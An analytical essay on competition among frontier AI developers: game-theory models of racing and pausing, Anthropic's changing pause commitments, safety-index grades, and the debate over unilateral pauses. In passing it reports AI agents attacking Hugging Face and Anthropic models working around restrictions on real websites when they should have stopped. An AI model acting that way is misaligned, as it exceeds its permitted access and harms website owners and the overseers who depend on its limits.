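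Hidden capabilities make cooperation harder. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, after a lag *L*. A firm that cheats then gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. Between the two limits, cooperation survives only if the lag is short enough. Greater danger makes cheating less tempting, so cooperation can survive a longer lag. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the maximum lag is about seven times longer at a hazard of 0.9 than at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag, and Amodei and Altman have both promised to admit some.

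The earlier finding that information is dangerous comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose their safety level once and can't punish anyone for cutting it. Knowing that a rival is close only makes them hurry. If companies can respond to each other, visibility also deters cheating. Openness is therefore more likely to help if it comes with an agreement to slow down than if it only shows companies how close the race is.

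Distrust can keep a race going even when both sides would rather stop. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses their exchange to introduce a model in which stopping is permanent. In the model, the race ends at a limited level of danger if firms see each other stop immediately, but it may continue until disaster strikes if they find out slowly.

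The same happens if each firm is confident enough that its rival is the kind that never stops. Every equilibrium is then a race to disaster, even if both firms would in fact stop if the other did. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. Bessent's statement that "the Chinese won't pause" could therefore help make that true if Beijing believes the same about Washington. We can't tell from the model whether Bessent is right about China.

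### How much of the speed comes from competition?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate the size of the effect. In the main example, three identical labs go through the same period as in Gan's study of pauses. At full speed, that period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each lab puts 5% of its compute into safety research, chooses how much to put into making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

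| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Months until the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One of three labs slows down alone | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | 69 (rivals about 20) | 57% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| A common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

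Two forces make the labs go faster than they would under a common rule. They compete for a commercial prize, and each counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the other labs bear the rest. A lab accepts another month's delay only if that reduces the danger by at least

*N*·*r* + *κ*·(*N* − 1)·*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how much a head start helps and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value. In the example this comes to 8.3% a month. Only 0.25% is impatience, while ignoring the danger to others adds 0.5% and the contest 7.5%. A common rule would accept the month for 0.25%.

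The contest causes much of the danger, but its share depends on what Gan changes first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's result. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

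No one measured how strong the competition is, either. Gan chose *κ* so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, and if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of *κ* produces that result. The numbers give the conditions needed for competition to explain such a race, but they aren't evidence that it explains the actual one.

Liability would address the danger that labs ignore. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that the race can stop only if developers bear the cost of ruin, and derives how much liability this would take. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe would still be 33% if labs counted all the danger they create but kept competing for the prize. Publishing every discovery immediately would remove both forces, because no lab could get ahead. But real labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

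A lab that slows down alone achieves only 27% of the reduction that the unlimited common rule would. Gan's formula for the prize implies that the lab's chance of winning falls from a third to about 1%. Whether its rivals also slow down depends on the ratio of the prize's value to what a losing lab keeps. For small changes, they slow down only if this ratio exceeds *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to spread if it has one rival than if it has several, which limits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful result about commitments.

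These figures make a common rule look worthwhile even if it changes the leader. If a good outcome under B is worth 0.6, the fall in risk from 75% to 47% would outweigh even a certain switch from A to B. Slowing down alone is a closer decision, and in this example it would be worthwhile only if the lab valued a rival's success at least about 0.3 times as much as its own. Both results depend on the very high starting risk.

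### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

People may not behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported an online experiment in which pairs of participants played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each additional one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

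Each Unsafe choice also raised a player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out their earnings if they won or tied. A player who always chose Unsafe reached the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later. The paper's central findings come from exploratory analyses they ran after seeing these results.

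In those analyses, participants responded to their rivals. Someone who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times higher odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out how participants had played in the first round. In the type of regression they had planned beforehand, the rival's last move and the player's position both narrowly missed significance.

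The experiment provides some evidence that people take more risks when their competitors do, but little evidence that being ahead makes people careful. It can't show how much danger competition adds, because every participant had a competitor. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

### What the models leave out about the winner

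The models can hardly find that the winner's identity matters if the developers are the same to begin with. They allow for these differences:

| Model | How developers can differ | Where identity enters |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability | A stronger team, or one with a bigger lead, can afford more safety |
| Polborn | How much they value winning | The player who most wants to win sets the risk for everyone |
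| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A public project can be more cautious than private firms | Its caution can influence the other firms |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Who is ahead at the start | The leader decides whether to wait for the follower |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether they would ever stop | Doubts about the rival can keep both racing |
| Gan | Not at all | It doesn't |
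| Young | Compute, expertise and tolerance for risk | Compute and expertise affect progress, but the payoff formula leaves out risk tolerance |

None of them includes a winner who would use AGI to set up a dictatorship, except as something a rival might fear. So they can't settle whether a Chinese victory would be worse than an American one, or whether preventing a Chinese victory would justify a more dangerous race.

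They help assess the narrower claim that a careful company should stay ahead because it is careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a careful winner would make everyone safer. But caution makes a team less likely to win. If one of two teams always chooses complete safety and the other takes no precautions, the careful team wins only if its capability exceeds the other team's by more than 1. That happens one time in eight at *μ* = 2 and about one time in three at *μ* = 5.

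In Polborn's model, the other team's technology could still cause the catastrophe even if the careful team won. A careful developer's lead protects people from a reckless follower only if the leader can stop the follower from building something equally dangerous later, or persuade it to be more careful.

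## Does a cautious developer in the lead make its rivals safer?

Anthropic builds a technology it considers dangerous, and defends this partly by pointing to its influence on other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and that one company that chooses well can make the whole industry safer. If he is right, a careful leader would also lower its rivals' risk, and the break-even condition leaves out the loss of that benefit when the leader falls behind.

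### Does the careful company have to be first?

Amodei writes that the race to the top means showing that careful practices are possible and letting competition spread them, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. A careful company that makes money shows its rivals that safety can sell. It can publish its safety methods for them to use. It attracts researchers who care about safety, so other employers have to match its practices to compete for them. Lawmakers can also work from its internal rules and risk analyses.

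Amodei's most concrete example is about recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. The only evidence for this is his own account, which doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that some candidates cite a practice mainly to get a job at Anthropic.

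Amodei says the race to the top works best from first place but still works to some extent from behind. None of these kinds of influence seems to require being first. Rivals can use a published method no matter who invented it, though the inventors need strong models to test it on. Customers and researchers may avoid a company whose models are far behind, but probably not one that trails by a month or two. Lawmakers can borrow a policy from any company that has made it work. Anthropic's greatest success as an example to others came in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was better than any model Anthropic had.

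A careful company could therefore give up a few months and keep most of its influence, as long as it stayed near the front. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument against Anthropic. He says the company is racing to superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and that this draws its rivals into both races, when it could have set the same example from second place. He also thinks that what Anthropic calls the top is still "woefully inadequate".

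The break-even condition can be used to estimate how much influence over rivals is worth. If A's good practice cut B's risk from 30% to 25% in the first example, the expected value would rise by only 0.003, compared with 0.048 from the delay, because B is unlikely to build AGI first. If A and B had equal chances, the gain would be 0.015, so influence is worth more when rivals are more likely to win. The figures would be higher if a follower's AI could still cause a catastrophe after the leader had built its own.

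### Companies founded to stop someone else from winning

OpenAI began with a similar worry about who would be first. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the most prominent company pursuing AGI, in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015.

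The founders soon had the same fear about one another. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator. Both emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. OpenAI's 2018 charter makes an unusual promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first.

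Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. His essay describes the founding as an attempt to make the industry safer by example and doesn't mention distrust of OpenAI. He was blunter when he discussed his departure with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025, saying that the leaders of an AI company must be trustworthy and that anyone who works for an insincere leader is contributing to something bad. This suggests that he distrusted OpenAI's leaders, but not that he left mainly because he expected them to win.

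Musk followed the same reasoning again in 2023, when he started xAI as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. Distrusting the expected winner evidently doesn't make a newcomer careful, since outside experts now give xAI some of the lowest safety grades in the industry.

OpenAI's entry almost certainly sped up the field. Its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led Google to rush out its own chatbot. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. The delay may have postponed the rush a little, but it couldn't prevent the rush because OpenAI also had a chatbot.

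Anthropic has since helped speed up the field. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. Some say it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

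Nobody can observe the industry as it would have been without Anthropic, so any estimate of the company's net effect is a guess. Gan's example of racing labs gives a sense of how much Anthropic would have to reduce risk to offset its own arrival. In that example, adding a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, so the new lab would have to cut everyone's risk by about 29% to make up for it. Getting other companies to publish better documents probably doesn't reduce risk that much. A safety method that worked on superintelligence and that everyone adopted could reduce it far more.

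### What did rivals copy?

The best evidence for the race to the top is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic must have stricter safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It was the first policy of its kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI published its version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

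In its own review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says some companies also introduced filters like the ones it uses to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic says voluntary frameworks helped inform those laws.

Governments also influenced the companies directly, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for its rivals' safety frameworks. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Google DeepMind released its own only days before the summit. Anthropic may still have had an indirect effect, because the summit's organisers had the first few frameworks as a model. OpenAI's framework is a clearer example of one company following another.

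Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would convince other companies and governments to act. It admits that this didn't work, partly because the tests were too ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, and longer laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. The US government, meanwhile, cared more about competitiveness. Anthropic also found that it might be unable to meet its strictest security standards without help from other companies and the government.

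Most of the practices that spread were ones a company could adopt without losing its place in the race, such as writing a framework or installing a filter. Similarly, under its current policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard only if it could do so at comparable or lower cost.

### What happened to the promise to pause?

The companies have a much worse record on pausing, which is expensive. Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, a passage PC Gamer quoted after the company dropped the commitment. Even the original policy had a footnote that let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and later versions made that exception much wider.

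| Version | When Anthropic would pause | What it said about competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | If it lacks the safeguards that a model's capabilities call for | It might loosen restrictions if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | The same | It might lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
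| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general promise. It would delay if it had a clear lead or if its close competitors had strong safeguards | It recommends the strictest safeguards to the whole industry and doesn't promise to adopt them alone |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with a clearer statement that it remains free to pause in other cases | The same |
| 3.4 (July 2026, still current in December) | The same | The same |

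In a *TIME* interview quoted by Semafor, one executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but warmed to it, because they had never thought a pause likely and the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. The new version also requires the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including powerful ones that it uses only internally. But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its word.

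The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). They apply to a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

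Neither promise covers a careless rival that is close behind. The disagreement about delay is over this situation, which is likely with leads of only a few months. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

Other companies have loosened their promises too. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. According to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Google DeepMind and Meta both dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally entirely. Krishan's source is Sabina Nong, who gathered the evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI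 Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies.

Imitation may also lower standards. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors six months before OpenAI introduced a similar one. When Anthropic dropped the general promise, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. The order of events doesn't prove that anyone copied Anthropic, because all of these companies faced the same competition.

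### How different are the companies?

The argument for keeping a careful company ahead also requires it to be much more careful than the others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, converts its experts' grades into scores in which 4 is an A and 0 is an F. Seven companies appear in both the 2026 index and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous summer:

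| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

Five of Anthropic's six rivals gained on it, as one would expect in a race to the top. But since the winter edition between these two, four of the companies' grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen. The institute has also changed what it measures. In 2026, for example, it added military use and the handling of major incidents, so small changes in the scores mean little.

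The grades for existential safety are more relevant to loss of control, because they partly reflect whether a company has a credible strategy for keeping control of very advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. By this measure, it hardly matters which of the top three builds AGI first. It may matter more whether one of them builds it before xAI or DeepSeek does, though nobody knows how much the safety measures behind a D+ reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

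Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the institute, is a critic of Anthropic, so bias in the company's favour is unlikely to explain why it ranks first. Tegmark told Krishan that he didn't know whether the top three did better because they were American or because they were the richest and had been working at it longest. If wealth explains the difference, some of the followers' improvement may come from their own growth and would have happened without Anthropic's example.

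The companies' conduct since the summer points to a small difference too. Amodei called the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents the most serious of several similar incidents across the industry, and acknowledged milder ones at Anthropic. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company judged the effects minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune and The Business Times reported that one police department whose website was involved called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the problem "unacceptable".

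A company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so incident counts would be a poor way to compare developers. Comparing what they gave up after finding a problem is more useful. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

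On November 30, Anthropic announced its own delay. Nolan reports that it postponed the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal, and that it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Postponing training slows Anthropic's own progress more than postponing only a release, which would let it keep advancing in private.

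OpenAI withheld a finished model that had failed its tests. Anthropic postponed one it hadn't trained yet and said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's decision was somewhat more cautious, but both companies gave up weeks rather than a year. OpenAI's decision came 16 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, so he may have influenced it, but OpenAI had good reasons of its own after July.

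Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is only weak evidence that safety can sell, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and one morning's rise can't show which news investors liked.

### Can a company police itself?

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, believes that Amodei means what he writes. But he argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's sincerity makes little difference, because his worries come second to his commercial ambitions and weren't enough to make him delay Anthropic's stock market listing, for example. Karpf says that the pacing proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way.

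The November listing raised a record sum of more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accusing the company of exploiting a reputation for safety while weakening its pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates.

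The history of the pause promise supports Karpf's prediction, since Anthropic dropped its most costly commitment before it had to keep it. But the company has sometimes accepted a loss, as when it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and forfeited the contract in February 2026, the same month it dropped the promise. Commercial interest evidently doesn't decide everything, but outsiders can't tell in advance which principles Anthropic will keep when they hurt its business.

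Anthropic answers that others should be able to hold it to its word. It has begun bringing outside evaluators into the company, though Karpf doubts that they can stay independent without government backing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for government power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI wrote in June that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, "not private companies acting alone", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Future of Life Institute's experts are sceptical of such statements because they found that OpenAI's positions on legislation didn't match its rhetoric.

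Karpf wants regulation too, but objects to letting the industry design it. He says Anthropic has only ever favoured rules that give it an advantage, such as making its rivals adopt the testing it already does. Some of what Amodei asked for in November is harder to explain that way. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed every rule. Both would expose Anthropic to costs it can't control.

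Amodei also wants a legal limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try such a wait on its own, but for only 14 days.

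## Should the safest company stop if its rivals continue?

A 14-day pause hardly affects who is in the lead. A company that wants to hold back for months, without knowing whether its rivals will too, has to decide when to start and how much of its lead to give up.

### The surgical pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by thousands of people, asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. But nobody argued for such a pause in a debate about pausing AI that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted later that year, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought* (2023). Progress might jump suddenly when the pause ended, a danger Bostrom also lists. The companies that cared most about safety were also the most likely to comply, so they would lose ground to the others.

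Some people preferred what Alexander calls a surgical pause. It starts just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers trying to make AI do what people intend learn more from advanced models. It ends just before rivals catch up. Alexander wrote that if the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the right length would be 1.9999 years.

A leading company could use the time its lead gives it for safety work, an approach Bostrom also finds relatively attractive. It could do this without a treaty, a law or a deal with anyone. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay while it has a clear lead is similar.

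A late pause delays dangerous AI by as much as an early one, and it gives researchers stronger models to work with during the pause. Suppose a company is *L* months ahead of its rival and *T* months of work away from dangerous AI. If the company stops now for *L* months, its rival catches up, and both reach dangerous AI after *T* + *L* months. If the company works for *T* months and then stops for *L*, the rival still reaches dangerous AI after *T* + *L* months.

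Nobody knows either number. Amodei thinks a disaster could be a year away or less, while other people in this debate see no path to extinction for years. Estimates of the lead are rough too. Amodei wrote in his November essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

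A company may stop too early and use up its lead while its models are still fairly harmless, or stop too late, after it has already built the dangerous system. It may also misjudge its lead. If it thinks it is five months ahead when it is only three, and it pauses for all five, its rival wins by two months. Alexander wrote that supporters of the surgical pause therefore want to be very conservative in estimating both when to stop and how long their lead is. A company with a three-month lead that keeps one month as a safety margin can pause for only two months.

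### The case against stopping alone

Alexander returned to the subject in autumn 2026 with *Against SURA*. SURA, or "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that a company worried about AI must stop whatever its rivals do, that its worried employees should resign even if they work on safety, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if others race on. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

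Mowshowitz reconstructs the argument from two kinds of plan. Plan A is a global pause, which Alexander supports, and Plan C covers everything else. Plan A would be better but will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C. Plan C works best if companies that take the danger seriously are ahead when AI becomes dangerous, because they could then agree to pause among themselves and use their lead for alignment research. SURA takes these companies out of the race. Alexander thinks it would also make a global pause less likely.

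On this account, SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four claims:

- Alignment is close to hopeless, at least during a race.
- Racing to build superintelligence is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences.
- Racing uses up time that people need.
- Resignations help to warn the public and bring about a pause.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds AGI first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, the overall chance of success is about 67%. Leaving the race for good would reduce that to 60% if the other developers became no safer, so leaving is worthwhile only if it raises their chance of success by at least about 7 percentage points.

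In Gan's example of three racing labs, one lab's slowdown cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, partly because the other two raced less hard. A famous company might also prompt governments to act by shutting down research it feared. But if its rivals hired its researchers and took over its customers, their AI would arrive sooner and be no safer.

Alexander's second choice, a joint pause, would avoid much of this problem. *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic proposed something like it in June 2026, including ways for companies to verify that global rivals had stopped or slowed down. A joint pause also lets the companies pause for longer, because they only have to stay ahead of the nearest rival outside the agreement. A company that is two months ahead of one rival and eight months ahead of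 the next can pause for two months alone, or eight if the closer rival joins.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the case for a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a conditional pause, in which a frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The company moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if nobody follows.

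The company also defines the pause for itself, in terms of its own teams and projects. This is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, although the company would later invite them and governments to help improve it.

Irving disagrees that it would be even easier to get companies to promise to stop if the others do. Such a promise commits a company to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies seldom do. His own version doesn't fully avoid this problem, since the company must eventually judge whether anyone has followed. But by then its rivals would have a real pause to respond to, and if the company has set a short deadline, it loses only a few months by judging wrongly.

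There is a little evidence about whether rivals stop when one company does. OpenAI halted some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic then did the same (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). But Anthropic had incidents of its own, so it may not have been responding to OpenAI at all.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November is a better test, because no incident prompted it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A matching delay would set OpenAI back much more than these proposals do.

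Rivals may also doubt that a pause is real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and would spend the six weeks on later stages it had planned anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, and a competitor that suspects this is happening has little reason to pause too.

### Trusting one's own side

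Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, attacks Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). As he describes it, the safety-minded companies race to widen their lead as much as possible, pause together when AI is about to become dangerous, work on making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin says this amounts to the same thing as open American jingoism about AI, because both sides believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, and conclude that they should build it faster.

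Buterin argues against Alexander by citing an old essay in which Alexander preferred "asymmetric weapons" such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, to violence, which works equally well for everyone. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would improve the world if everybody did the same, and Plan C fails this test because any developer can tell itself that it is the careful one. He says he has some sympathy for Chinese companies that release models for anyone to download, since people outside the leading companies have good reason not to want a small group in one country to control the technology.

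The industry's history supports Buterin here, since distrust of the expected winner led to both OpenAI and xAI, and each added to the race. Plan C differs from ordinary racing in its last steps, when the leader stops. Until then, outsiders can't tell a company that plans to stop from one that doesn't, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one general promise to pause.

Alexander answered that he had put a global pause first and a pause among safety-minded companies second. He accepted that the second might fail. What he rejected was the idea that the better side should then surrender. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes his four comparisons:

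- He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out.
- War is evil, but Ukraine shouldn't surrender alone.
- A country shouldn't scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.
- He hates Twitter but stays, because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

Ben Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what the better side is building. He imagines drug cartels arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, while a second militia plans to overthrow it first and restore democracy afterwards. In another example, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction because a worse country is doing so. He also describes a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's, and asks whether a decent employee should stay there.

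A Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger Ukraine, whereas Pace's doomsday device endangers everyone no matter who owns it. The two comparisons therefore make different assumptions about how much safer the careful company's AI would be. By RogerDearnaley's figures, that AI would have a one in five chance of going wrong, and a rival's would have a two in five chance. The Ukraine comparison understates the danger of the careful company's AI, while the doomsday device comparison leaves out that the careful company would halve the risk.

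In Pace's first two examples, somebody has also already stopped the first group, and the question is what to do about the second. A government that could restrain every developer would be in that position and should restrain them all, but a company whose rivals are still racing is in a different position. The story of the doomsday device fits the employee's choice better, because in it the competitor keeps working.

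### Is it wrong to help build it?

Mowshowitz argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too, unless they have a very good reason to continue. He says he isn't a deontologist (someone who judges acts by rules as well as by results), but he still finds it hard not to see such work as wrong.

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well fail and that much of the hope depends on what happens then. He also accepts that SURA would wreck Plan C if every safety-minded company and employee followed it completely. But he doubts that anyone faces that choice. One researcher who resigns and warns the public barely weakens a large company, and the warning could help both plans. He therefore expects reasonable versions of SURA to do more good than harm, even if a global pause never happens.

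Alexander's objection is more convincing against a long halt by a whole company than against a resignation. A company can lose a few researchers and stay at the frontier, but it can't expect to stay there if it halts frontier training for a year.

Amodei, who leads Anthropic, writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. He opposes a halt because he thinks AI can be built safely, its benefits are great and authoritarian states must not build it first. Mowshowitz replies that this position assumes good management and moderate caution can reduce the danger to an acceptable level. If they can't, a careful company that keeps going does little for safety and speeds everyone up.

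Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) that people who oppose slowing down often avoid considering realistic situations in which humanity survives only by slowing down. If such situations exist, he argues, refusing to slow down means that in them "our plan is to die". He wants to build the ability to slow down and thinks that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. But he worries that restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and he thinks these harms can sometimes outweigh the benefits.

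### Stopping too early and stopping too little

Nicholas Decker, who writes about economics, defends keeping the lead on commercial grounds in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that companies can reduce the risk by monitoring their models more closely during training or by delaying when something looks dangerous. Both take money or time, which a company can spare only if it is ahead of its rivals and has some market power. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

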